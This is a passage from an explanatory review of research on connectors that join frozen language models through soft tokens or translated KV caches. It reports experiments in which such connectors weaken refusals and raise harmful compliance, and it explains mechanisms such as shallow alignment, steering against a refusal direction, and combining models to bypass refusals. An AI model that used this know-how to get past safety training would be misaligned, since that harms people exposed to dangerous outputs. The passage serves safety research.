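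The threshold in the example is another simplification. Most current language models rescale the hidden state before each layer uses it, so the threshold applies more nearly to the component divided by the state's length. Suppose that h and z both have length 1, with components of 0.6 and −0.6 along r, and that their remaining parts are at right angles to each other. The blended state then has length 0.7, and its component of 0.30 becomes 0.43 after rescaling, which is above the threshold again. If the remaining parts point the same way, the length is 0.85 and the rescaled component is 0.35, so the refusal is lost. Whether the refusal survives can therefore depend on parts of z that have nothing to do with refusal.

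Later layers are also nonlinear, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed added vector depends on both the hidden state it is added to and the computation that follows. The value of z·r alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. This weakens both any precise prediction that a connector will remove refusals and any assurance that a small α will preserve them.

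### Do connectors leave the space the receiver knows?

The third step of the argument is the assumption that connectors supply hidden states that no text produces. This is almost certainly true if it means that no text produces exactly the same state. A model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts, so text can produce only finitely many hidden states at a given layer, while the space of possible states is continuous. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, turn this observation into theorems about activation steering, which adds a vector v to the hidden state at every token position.

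Their first theorem covers random vectors, and another covers the vectors made by subtracting averages, described above. In both cases, the probability that a steered state equals the state produced by any text is zero. A third theorem shows that even if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next. The proofs treat the squared distance between the steered state and a text's state as a real-analytic function (a type of smooth function) of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so a single example of weights with a nonzero distance is enough to show that the states almost surely differ.

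The theorems do not cover connectors, since a connector's vector changes with each query. A similar result would probably hold for connectors, but it would mean little by itself, because adding a tiny harmless error to a hidden state would also move it outside the finite set of states that text can produce. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to those text states, and their proofs do not account for rounding in real computers.

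Their experiments, which used three small chat models, are more informative. They tried to recover the text behind a hidden state by testing every token in turn. This worked for ordinary states but failed at the first token for every steered state. When they instead took the closest available token at each position, the result was usually the original prompt. For steering against refusal, the nearest text was therefore usually a request that the model would normally refuse, yet the steered model answered it. This shows that closeness to familiar text does not guarantee familiar behaviour.

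Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering a model into bad behaviour does not show that a user could do the same with a prompt. The converse matters more for composed systems, because a connector has access to hidden states that an ordinary user lacks. Passing every text-based safety test therefore does not show how the receiver will behave in the states the connector creates.

#### Evidence from linear bridges

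Kielian and colleagues measured how far the outputs of trained connectors are from text embeddings at the receiver's input. They compared 12,000 soft tokens, produced by four speech connectors for Gemma-2-2B, with the embeddings of 163,983 vocabulary tokens. Only two soft tokens had a vocabulary embedding among their ten nearest neighbours, and the highest cosine similarity between the two groups was 0.189. The groups also vary along different directions. Of the 2,304 directions, the 64 that matter most for the vocabulary account for 28% of the embeddings' total squared length but only 5 to 7% of the soft tokens'. Soft-token vectors for the Gemma models were about as long as word embeddings, while those for Qwen2.5-1.5B were almost 13 times as long.

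The outputs of these connectors are clearly outside the region that words occupy, yet the receiver transcribes accurately from them. But because each connector uses a single matrix, its outputs can span at most 417 or 769 of the 2,304 dimensions, depending on the speech encoder. Kielian and colleagues did not test safety, so it is unknown whether that range includes inputs that suppress refusal.

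Another experiment tested what happens when a connector gets a kind of input it was not fitted to. It used a speech connector trained for one language model and a bridge, a linear map that carries the connector's soft tokens into the input space of a second language model. Bridges fitted only on vocabulary or text all failed, and none of their 628,167 transcriptions had an error rate below 50%. Some of these bridges failed even though they produced vectors about as close to real embeddings as real embeddings are to one another. Bridges fitted on the speech connector's own outputs did much better, and the best had an error rate of 3.22%, about the same as the original connector with the first model.

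Bridges fitted on one speech encoder's connector failed completely on the other encoder's connector in 14 of 16 cases. Kielian and colleagues also trained a second connector for the same encoder, with the same starting weights and data order but a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Through the existing bridge, the error rate rose from 3.22% to 40.49%, and 286 of the 2,620 outputs were empty. A bridge fitted on connectors from both encoders worked for both, so the problem was that training covered too few connectors rather than a limit of linear maps.

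The transcription experiments show that a frozen receiver can work well with one connector and fail with a very similar one. Test results for one connector are therefore weak evidence about another, even when the frozen models are identical. However, transcription is a different behaviour from refusal, and a model that cannot understand a request may well do nothing dangerous.

### Proofs about combined systems

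A separate line of argument asks whether the safety of parts can ever guarantee the safety of a whole. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents an AI system as a set of capabilities together with rules for combining them. A rule states that having certain capabilities together produces another. For a set A, the closure cl(A) contains everything that A can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when

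cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

i.e. when nothing forbidden is within reach. Spera proves that two sets can each be safe while their union is not. The smallest case has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → f

One agent has u₁ and the other has u₂. The rule for reaching the forbidden f needs both, so the agents can reach f together but neither can reach it alone. This failure requires a rule with more than one prerequisite. If every rule had only one, then one of the agents could already reach anything they could reach together.

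The proof is a few lines long, and Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians know the same pattern from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents. In a sample of recorded tasks that used several software tools, 42.6% contained at least one joint condition. This shows that joint conditions are common, but because the tasks were ordinary, it doesn't show how common dangerous ones are.

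In CALM, two joined models solved sums that neither could solve alone, because one knew which numbers the made-up names stood for and the other could do arithmetic. Joining models could make a harmful task possible in the same way if each model can do the part that the other can't.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a related proposition that comes closer to the question of refusals. They treat an agent as a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has received so far. For each number k they define two policies:

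- α_k sends the number k to the other agent and stops.
- β_k runs a dangerous program if it receives the number k, and otherwise stops.

Here α_k names a policy and is unrelated to the blending share α. Each policy is safe alone, because α_k never runs anything and β_k never receives its number. A pair (α_i, β_j) is unsafe exactly when i = j. Pairing does not change β_j, which could already run the program, but the message from α_i determines whether it does.

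Franco and Gershenson count a policy as safe in isolation if it behaves safely on every initial input, but that test never includes messages from another agent. A tester who also sent β_k every possible number would find the problem without needing β_k's partner. Text-based safety tests of a frozen receiver similarly leave out the connector's output.

A further proposition is that there can be no list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. For any two different numbers i and j, the pairs (α_i, β_j) and (α_j, β_i) are both safe, so such a list would have to include all four agents. But then α_i and β_i would both be on the list, even though they are unsafe together.

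### What the proofs leave open

These results show that safe parts don't always make a safe whole, but they don't rule out every guarantee. Franco and Gershenson's list has to approve all safe combinations as well as exclude all unsafe ones. A more cautious list could admit only agents that never run a dangerous program, whatever messages they receive. Every pair drawn from it would be safe by their definition, but the list would reject many agents that are harmless in practice. For a frozen language model, the equivalent condition would be to refuse harmful requests in every hidden state a connector could create. Chat models that stop refusing when someone removes one direction do not meet that condition in general, but a connector with a restricted range of outputs might never create the states in which they stop refusing.

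Spera's theorem also concerns what a system can do, not what it tends to do. A system may gain the ability to carry out a harmful task and still refuse every request for it, and a connector may remove refusals without adding any capability if the receiver already had the knowledge. The theorem is therefore much more relevant to the claim in Armstrong and colleagues' ethics statement that the graph adds no capabilities than to their claim that alignment survives. Franco and Gershenson's proposition is more relevant to the second claim, but somebody put a trigger in their β agents, whereas developers of chat models try to remove such triggers.

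Both proofs apply equally to models that exchange written messages, so keeping the models separate would not avoid the problem. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which combined language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models. Jones and colleagues chose the combinations to bypass the models' refusals, so the figures do not measure how often combined models produce vulnerable code when nobody is trying to make them.

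The proofs also don't show how common harm is, since they would hold whether one trained connector in a million caused it or all of them did. The blending example suggests that a connector is unlikely to remove the refusal purely by accident when α is low. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, along any given direction. With α = 0.25, removing the refusal in the example takes a component of −0.2, which is about 13 times as large in magnitude. A random vector would almost never have a component that large unless it were much longer.

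Trained connectors, however, do not produce random vectors. Kielian and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.23 between pairs of soft tokens from their speech connectors, so the outputs share a common component whatever the recording. This component would push the receiver in the same direction on every input. It could weaken refusals across many requests if it pointed against refusal, but might have little effect if it were at right angles to it. Its direction depends on the receiver and the training data, so builders have to measure the effect in the trained system.

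## Connectors trained on harmless tasks

In September 2026, Huzaifa and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether frozen models still refuse harmful requests when joined by connectors. They trained the connectors only on mathematics problems. All three connected systems complied with more harmful requests than the same frozen models did when exchanging written messages.

### Three systems, joined in two ways

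| System | Frozen models and their roles | Trained weights in the connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | Llama-3.2-3B plans, Qwen2.5-3B answers | 27.3 million |
| Sequential | Gemma-3-1B plans, Llama-3.2-1B refines the plan, Qwen3-1.7B answers | 36.5 million |
| Mixture | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B contribute as experts, Qwen3-8B answers | 111.2 million |

In both the text and connector versions, each model reads the user's request as ordinary text, even when the request is harmful. This differs from setups where the receiving model gets the text only as a translated KV cache. The receiving model's prompt also has a place for a message from the previous model, for instance after the word "Plan:". In the text version, the previous model writes this message. In the connector version, the connector turns up to 80 of that model's hidden states into soft tokens, which go in the same place.

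The connector design, with small changes, and the 1,904 training examples come from Zou and colleagues, who took their mathematics problems from a collection called s1K. Training was supervised, meaning that it adjusted the connectors to make the reference answers more probable. Zou and colleagues had also trained their own connectors on medicine, programming and tool use. They reported accuracy, speed and cost, but no safety tests.

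Huzaifa and colleagues measured harmful compliance on 1,133 requests from four benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and AdvBench) and averaged the four scores. They measured usefulness on 500 mathematics problems (MATH500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| System | Messages | Harmful compliance | MATH500 (% correct) | GPQA-Diamond (% correct) | Tokens used |
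|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | Text | 4.4 | 51.5 | 33.7 | 729 |
| Two-agent | Connector | 31.1 | 65.3 | 35.7 | 511 |
| Sequential | Text | 3.2 | 58.3 | 26.6 | 1,042 |
| Sequential | Connector | 31.7 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 501 |
| Mixture | Text | 12.5 | 80.6 | 34.7 | 1,123 |
| Mixture | Connector | 20.8 | 76.8 | 43.2 | 532 |

Five of the six usefulness scores improved, and the systems used 30 to 53% fewer tokens. A builder who checked only accuracy and token use would have had good reason to prefer the connectors. But some of the gains were small. On GPQA-Diamond, the two-agent system answered about four more questions correctly, and the sequential system about seven more. Only the two-agent system's gain of 13.8 points on MATH500 is clearly too large to be due to chance.

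The increases in harmful compliance are more consistent. Across three systems and four sets of requests, the score rose in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the mixture system's StrongREJECT score, which fell from 18.8 to 11.8, while its HarmBench score rose from 19.4 to 29.4. Only StrongREJECT uses a graded scale, so the mixture system may have complied more often but less usefully.

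The paper gives one figure per system and no spread across repeated training runs. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning runs differing only in their random seed could differ by as much as 26 points in harmful compliance, although the median gap was 5. Chance could therefore have affected the size of any one increase but is unlikely to have produced all three.

#### Comparison with the receiver alone

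Measuring how far a connector moves a system from its receiver's native behaviour requires testing the receiver alone, as Huzaifa and colleagues did for the two-agent system. The receiver's harmful compliance was 9.0 on its own. Written messages lowered it to 4.4, and the trained connector raised it to 31.1. Of the 26.7-point gap between text and connector, 22.1 points therefore come from the connector weakening the receiver's own refusals. The other 4.6 are a benefit of written messages that the connector did not provide. That benefit may come from the planner, which also has safety training and can write a refusal or warning for the receiver to read.

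The paper gives no such baseline for the sequential and mixture systems, so it is unclear how their increases divide.

### How the answers begin

Huzaifa and colleagues then examined the first token of the receiver's answers to harmful requests. They also forced the answers to begin with a refusal and measured harmful compliance again. The figures below are for the two-agent system. The paper reports no forced-refusal result for the text version.

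| Receiver's condition | Probability of opening with a refusal | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance after a forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.820 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| With an untrained connector | 0.943 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| With written messages | 0.841 | 4.4 | |
| With the trained connector | 0.289 | 31.1 | 0.0 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For the receiver alone, the odds of opening with a refusal are 0.820/0.180, or about 4.6 to 1. With the trained connector, they are 0.289/0.711, or about 0.41 to 1. That is about one-eleventh of the odds for the receiver alone and about one-fortieth of the odds with the untrained connector.

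The untrained connector is the most informative control in the experiment because it has the same architecture as the trained one and writes to the same place in the prompt. With it, harmful compliance stayed about where it was for the receiver alone, and the receiver became more likely to open with a refusal. Unfamiliar vectors in the prompt are therefore not enough to disrupt refusals. The training caused the change, even though the training data contained only mathematics. This also fits the expectation that a random push will rarely point far along the refusal direction, whereas a trained one may.

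The first-token measure does not fully explain harmful compliance. With the untrained connector, answers had a 5.7% chance of opening without a refusal, but harmful compliance was 8.5%. Some answers that the measure counts as refusals must have gone on to help, unless the two figures come from different requests. Text and the receiver alone also had almost the same chance of an opening refusal, 84% and 82%, but their harmful compliance differed by a factor of two.

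#### Forcing a single word

Huzaifa and colleagues restored refusals by forcing the trained system to begin its answer with a given word or short phrase. Harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to 9.6 when the answer began with "I", to 3.7 with "No", to 1.6 with "Sorry", and to 0 with a five-token refusal.

They describe these results as recovering 69%, 88%, 95% and 100% of the connector's effect. Those percentages measure the fall from 31.1 towards zero, but the receiver alone scores 9.0, so the connector accounts for only 22.1 of the 31.1 points. Against that baseline, the single word "I" undid about 97% of the increase, and the other openings made the system safer than the receiver alone.

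The result for "I" is the most interesting because a reply that starts with that word can still either refuse ("I'm sorry") or comply ("I would start by"). Even with the soft tokens in its prompt, the receiver complied about as rarely after "I" as it does on its own. It could evidently still refuse, but the connector had made it much less likely to start a refusal.

### Shallow safety alignment

Changing one or two tokens can have such a large effect because safety training mainly changes how answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They call alignment shallow when it changes a model's output probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of an answer.

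To measure this, they took harmful answers y to requests x and compared a safety-trained model with its pretrained counterpart at each position k:

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here π_aligned and π_base are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two models make the same prediction and grows the more their predictions differ. In both the Llama and Gemma models tested, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as a model without safety training would.

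Qi and colleagues trace this to the training procedure. People writing example answers do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. When training uses ratings of the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no correction for what it would write after one.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes using the concentration on early tokens, still describes the alignment of present models as shallow. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a linear classifier could distinguish harmful from safe requests before the answer began, but did little better than chance after an affirmative opening. The information may still be present in a different form, since Chua and colleagues found a harmfulness direction in hidden states during the answer.

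To suppress refusal, a connector in front of a shallowly aligned receiver only has to change the hidden state from which the receiver computes its first token. Cao and colleagues found a change at this position in fine-tuned models that had lost refusals. After 25 of 200 training steps, the separation there between harmful and harmless requests had already fallen to half its original size. The researchers do not claim that this change causes the loss of refusals, and no one has made the same measurement in receivers with trained connectors.

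Shallow alignment also weakens the evidence from forced openings. Qi and colleagues forced two pretrained models with no safety training to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Language models learn from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology. A five-token refusal might therefore have brought harmful compliance close to zero even if the connector had cancelled all the effects of safety training. The result from forcing only the word "I" is better evidence that the capacity to refuse survived.

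### Content or a constant push

A trained connector could weaken refusals in two ways. The sender's hidden states might carry something specific, such as the beginnings of a plan for the harmful task, and the receiver might act on it. Or the connector might shift the receiver in roughly the same way whatever prompt the sender reads. The averages Huzaifa and colleagues report are compatible with both explanations.

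*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) describes a test that can separate these possibilities by comparing the receiver's predictions when it gets the right message, no message, or a message from another example. If a message about a different request weakened refusals just as much, the message's content would not be the cause. Huzaifa and colleagues do not report this test. In one of their published examples, two agents answer a request for criminal instructions, and the answer opens with "Step 1", the format that the planner's prompt requests for plans. The receiver might have picked up this format from the planner's message, or from a general habit of answering in steps that the connector learned on mathematics.

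A constant push is plausible because fixed soft tokens can weaken safety by themselves. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared ways of adapting language models by training few weights. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning, which train soft tokens for the model's input and leave its layers unchanged, tended to reduce safety and gave more variable results. LoRA and the related method IA³ had higher median gains in safety. Mistral's safety dropped most, especially with P-tuning. Qwen and Gemma stayed near their original levels with LoRA and IA³ but declined with P-tuning.

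This counts against the case for freezing, because the methods that interfered least with the model's layers did worse on safety than methods that changed what the layers compute. Prompt-tuning has no sender, so the comparison with connectors is inexact, but the result suggests that training at the input is not inherently safer than changing the layers.

### The same data with a different training method

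Huzaifa and colleagues also trained the connectors by reinforcement learning, starting from the same untrained weights and again using only harmless mathematics data.

In supervised training, the connector learns to make a given solution more probable token by token. In the reinforcement learning method they used, called GRPO, the system writes several answers to the same question and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward R. Training then weights each answer by

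A = (R − R̄) / σ

where R̄ is the average reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. (In practice a tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. The connector is thus learning from answers that the system can already produce.

| System | Harmful compliance, supervised | Harmful compliance, reinforcement learning | MATH500, supervised | MATH500, reinforcement learning |
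|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent | 31.1 | 7.9 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Sequential | 31.7 | 19.6 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Mixture | 20.8 | 5.7 | 76.8 | 79.0 |

Every system had lower harmful compliance with reinforcement learning, and none lost accuracy on MATH500. The two-agent system scored 7.9 on harmful compliance, slightly below the receiver alone at 9.0, so the connector added a useful skill and left refusals about as strong as before. The mixture system complied less than its text version, which scored 12.5.

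The sequential system is an exception, which rules out a general recommendation. Its score of 19.6 is about six times that of its text version. Much of its improvement over supervised training came from AdvBench, where compliance fell from 26.1 to 4.0, while on StrongREJECT it fell only from 35.0 to 31.8. Testing only on AdvBench after reinforcement learning would have missed most of the remaining problem.

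These results show that a connector can be useful without weakening refusals. They also show how much a connector can change the behavior of frozen models. Huzaifa and colleagues found that deliberately tampering with connectors can raise harmful compliance far above the levels in the table, and that training the connectors further can lower it again.

### Why supervised training does more damage

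Huzaifa and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that training on harmless tasks rewards the system for completing them and contains nothing that would preserve refusals. The connector may therefore learn to steer the receiver towards answering any question.

The lack of a training signal to preserve refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't reward refusals either. It explains why training could weaken refusals, but not why supervised training weakened them so much more than reinforcement learning did.

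How far each method moves the system from its starting point may explain the difference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model as the two-agent system's receiver, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's earlier skills much better than supervised training did. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task predicted how much the model forgot. A curve fitted to this relation explained 71% of the variance in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

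Their explanation is that a problem usually has many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and strengthens the good ones, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Supervised training pulls the model towards one set of answers, which may be far from its own.

For connectors, the starting point in this idea is the system with its untrained connector, not the receiver alone. The distinction makes little difference in the two-agent system, because its harmful compliance was 8.5 with an untrained connector. Harmful compliance was 7.9 after reinforcement learning and 31.1 after supervised training. These results fit the explanation well, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured general skills rather than refusals, and Huzaifa and colleagues did not report how far their systems moved in KL divergence.

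Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on answers written by a model that had gone through reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. To test whether the distance between the training answers and the system's own causes the damage, a builder could train a connector in the same way, on correct answers from a system whose connector came from reinforcement learning. If harmful compliance stayed near 8 in the two-agent system, that distance would be the likely cause. If it rose towards 31, something else about supervised training would have to explain the damage, such as the supervised connectors' use of intermediate targets suited to each system's structure.

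#### Evidence from single models

Experiments on single models show a similar contrast. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on reasoning tasks. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning on answers that software can check, but rose by 24.8 points after supervised training. This comparison is less controlled than the one for connectors, because the supervised models came from other groups and were trained on different data.

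Cho and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can leave safety unchanged, assuming that training penalizes moving away from the original model and that an answer's chance of being correct is statistically independent of its chance of being safe. The proof treats each prompt separately, but a connector uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its output for a harmful request. The loss that Huzaifa and colleagues give for their reinforcement learning also lacks the penalty. The proof therefore does not explain their result, though the experiments are consistent with its conclusion.

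The type of mathematics data may also matter. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on the school problems in GSM8K, refusals mostly survived. Cho and colleagues tested s1.1-32B, a supervised model from the project that compiled s1K, the source of the problems used to train the connectors. It gave harmful responses to 50.3% of the prompts in the largest of their five harmful sets, compared with 9.9% for the model it started from. A connector trained on GSM8K might therefore do less damage than one trained on problems from s1K. Alternatively, connectors may be more sensitive than LoRA to any mathematics data, because they start from random weights and have to learn how to influence the receiver. Training the same connector separately on each dataset would help to decide between these possibilities.

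### The reach of the result

The models in the experiment have about one to eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Larger receivers might be more likely to keep refusing, or they might interpret a connector's signals better and respond to them more strongly. The mixture system has the largest receiver and the smallest increase with supervised training, but it also differs from the others in structure and number of trained weights, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

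All the connectors write soft tokens at the receiver's input and were trained on mathematics. Training on ordinary instructions might do more harm, as it did in the single models that Cao and colleagues studied, while a mixture that includes refusals might do less.

The safety tests also use a prompt that favours compliance. It instructs the final model to "Respond directly and completely to the request below", which the mathematics prompt does not. The text and connector versions share this prompt, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them. But the trained connector might make the receiver more responsive to this instruction, in which case a neutral prompt would show a smaller increase. Results could differ again in a product that instructs its models to decline dangerous requests.

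Automatic judges produced all the harmful-compliance scores. The HarmBench classifier can count an answer as compliant even if it includes warnings, and the paper reports no check of the judges against human readers. Judging errors common to both versions would largely cancel out in the comparison, but errors that depend on style might not, because the connectors changed how answers begin and may have changed their format.

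Finally, the experiment does not test honesty, goals or over-refusal. The missing over-refusal test matters most for the connectors trained by reinforcement learning. Their MATH500 scores rule out a system that refuses everything, but their low compliance with harmful requests could still come partly from a tendency to refuse any request that looks dangerous, even a harmless one.

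## Connectors trained to reproduce the receiver's own internal state

Huzaifa and colleagues trained their connectors on correct answers, which made the connectors push their receivers towards answering. A state-matching connector is trained only to reproduce the internal state of the native run, including whatever in that state leads to a refusal, so one might expect refusals to survive.

Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, using connectors that translate KV caches. Most of the paper concerns attacks, but one condition has no attacker, and a sender with its safety training intact processes ordinary harmful requests. Harmful compliance still rose significantly in 13 of 24 settings.

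### How the cache changes hands

Suppose that the prompt, including the chat format's own markers, has n tokens. The transfer has four steps:

1. The sender reads the first n − 1 tokens and stores their keys and values at every layer.
2. The connector translates them into keys and values for the receiver's layers.
3. The receiver takes the translated cache as its own and processes only token n, the last of the markers that open the assistant's turn.
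4. The receiver writes the answer, attending to the translated cache and to the entries it adds itself.

In the native run, the receiver reads all n tokens. Everything else is the same, so any systematic difference between the answers comes from the cache. In the other run, the receiver never reads the request itself, unlike Huzaifa and colleagues' receivers.

Builders accept this because it saves time. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, translated the cache of a 32,000-token prompt in 0.28 seconds, while the receiver needed 7 seconds to read the prompt itself. Their connector is a linear regression. Both models read 500 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each layer of the receiver has several attention heads, which are separate attention computations running side by side. For each head, the matrix X holds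 the sender's keys for about 128,000 tokens and Y holds the receiver's own keys for the same tokens. The connector's weights are then

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This choice minimises the squared error plus a small penalty, set by λ, that keeps the solution stable. A second regression fits the values in the same way. X combines several of the sender's layers because no single layer predicts the receiver's keys well. Models rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the software undoes the sender's rotation before translating and applies the receiver's afterwards.

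For a Qwen3 pair with a 14-billion-weight sender and a 32-billion-weight receiver, R² was 0.79 for keys and 0.65 for values. The receiver kept 97.6% of its native accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks. A Ministral pair kept only 42%, but Baser and colleagues traced that failure to how the rotation was handled. In their version, the same pair scored 68.4% on MMLU, compared with 72.2% natively.

### Ordinary harmful requests

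Baser and colleagues used one pair of models from each of three families, with the smaller model as sender. They tested four kinds of connector, two of which come from Heo and colleagues. These two are the regression and a small neural network (MLP) trained on the same error. The third, CacheBridge, fits separate linear maps for individual heads. The fourth, SwaT, uses trained attention and can also join models with different tokenizers. Baser and colleagues fitted every connector once on FineWeb-Edu and once on UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, giving 24 settings.

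Each system then received 240 HarmBench requests. Alone, the Qwen, Llama and Ministral receivers complied with 18.8%, 30.0% and 25.0% of them, and the senders with 23.3%, 24.6% and 28.8%. The table gives the change from the receiver's standalone rate, in percentage points.

| Connector and fitting text | Qwen3, 14B to 32B | Llama 3, 3B to 8B | Ministral 3, 8B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, web pages | +1.7 | −15.8 | +10.0 |
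| Regression, chat | +8.8 | −7.9 | +9.2 |
| CacheBridge, web pages | +1.2 | −12.1 | +5.8 |
| CacheBridge, chat | +6.2 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| MLP, web pages | +4.6 | −6.7 | +7.9 |
| MLP, chat | +12.5 | +16.7 | +7.9 |
| SwaT, web pages | −7.5 | +13.3 | +12.1 |
| SwaT, chat | +7.1 | +5.4 | +24.6 |

The average change is +4.6 points, much less than the 22.1 points that a supervised connector added to its receiver's native rate in Huzaifa and colleagues' two-agent system. The averages by family are +10.0 for Ministral, +4.3 for Qwen and −0.5 for Llama. In the worst setting, the Ministral receiver went from complying with a quarter of the requests to about half.

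The rises are unlikely to be noise. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests at the 5% level. All 13 rises also held when the models sampled their answers instead of always taking the most probable token. Repeated runs differed by up to 2 points, so the smallest changes in the table could be variation between runs. A second automatic judge agreed with the HarmBench classifier on 91.2% of answers across the whole study, but nobody checked a sample of the composed systems' answers by hand.

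On Llama, four of the eight connectors lowered harmful compliance significantly, but only the gains of the regression and CacheBridge fitted on web pages held under sampling. None of the four made the receiver refuse everything. It refused 4.8 to 7.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 6.8% natively. Through the two connectors whose gains held, however, the receiver's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% to 66.4% and 59.6%, so some of the drop in harmful compliance may reflect lost capability rather than more refusals.

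With the roles reversed, so that the larger model was the sender and the smaller one the receiver, harmful compliance still rose significantly in 15 of 24 settings, mostly with SwaT or with connectors fitted on chat. Baser and colleagues also used SwaT to join three pairs of models from different families, fitting each pair separately on two texts. Four of the six resulting systems complied with harmful requests significantly more often, and the other two, both fitted on web pages, showed no significant change. The largest rise was 32.9 percentage points, from 28.8% to about 62%, with Qwen3-8B as sender and Llama-3.1-8B as receiver.

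### Is the receiver simply damaged?

Translation lowers the receiver's accuracy by 3.0 to 14.4 points on MMLU in the 24 settings, and by up to 46 points on GSM8K. If general damage caused the lost refusals, the connectors that reduced accuracy the most should also have raised harmful compliance the most. Baser and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.40 between the loss on GSM8K and the rise in harmful compliance, so larger losses tended to go with smaller rises. Because the 24 settings share models and methods, this correlation is too weak to establish that damage protects against harmful compliance, but it is hard to reconcile with damage as the main cause.

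The worst of the 24 settings fits the same pattern. With SwaT fitted on chat, the Ministral receiver's harmful compliance nearly doubled, while its GSM8K accuracy was 90.4%, slightly above its native 88.0%. But damage and lost refusals can also occur together. In the system with the 32.9-point rise, which joined Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 87.6% to 30.0%.

### What the receiver inherits

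Another possibility is that the receiver adopts the sender's decision about whether to refuse. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested how much of a behaviour the cache carries. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on twelve narrow behaviours, then let one version of a model read the prompt and the other write the answer. They needed no connector because the two versions are similar enough to use each other's caches directly.

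When the fine-tuned version processed the prompt and the original model produced the answer, the original largely picked up trained behaviors such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. When the roles were reversed, the fine-tuned version mostly lost those behaviors, even though it produced the answer. But skills such as extracting structured records or converting spelling into pronunciation depended mostly on which model's weights produced the answer. This difference would explain how a transfer can change refusals while leaving accuracy nearly intact.

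The parallel with safety training is imperfect because Loos and Eberle trained their models to refuse harmless requests, using a light form of fine-tuning. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the habits depended less on the cache. Developers' safety training is far more extensive, so refusals of harmful requests may depend more on the weights. Some behaviours, such as giving bad medical advice, also depended heavily on which version of the model read the last token of the prompt. In Baser and colleagues' systems, the receiver reads that token itself, so it keeps some influence.

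In those systems, a sender without safety training passes on part of its readiness to comply. But this inheritance can't account for the results with ordinary senders. If the receivers had adopted their senders' rates, harmful compliance would have risen by 4.5 points on Qwen and 3.8 on Ministral, and fallen by 5.4 on Llama, where the sender is the safer model. In seven of the 13 significant rises, compliance ended significantly above the sender's own rate. In the four significant falls on Llama, it ended between 14.2% and 23.3%, below the rates of both models. The translation must therefore add something that neither model shows alone.

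### The text used for fitting

Harmful compliance rose by an average of 1.2 points when connectors were fitted on web pages and 8.0 points when they were fitted on chat, across twelve settings for each text. Average GSM8K accuracy was similar, at 74.5% with web pages and 76.9% with chat. Chat produced higher compliance in eight of the twelve matched comparisons, including all four on Qwen but only one on Ministral.

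This seems odd, since the test requests look much more like chat than like web pages. One explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that the assistant nearly always answers in ordinary conversations. The internal states at the tokens that mark the start of its turn would then almost always lead to an answer, and a connector trained on them could learn to reproduce such states whatever the request. Loos and Eberle's results make this more plausible, because much of the trained behaviour in their models entered through a few positions, often markers that were identical in every training example.

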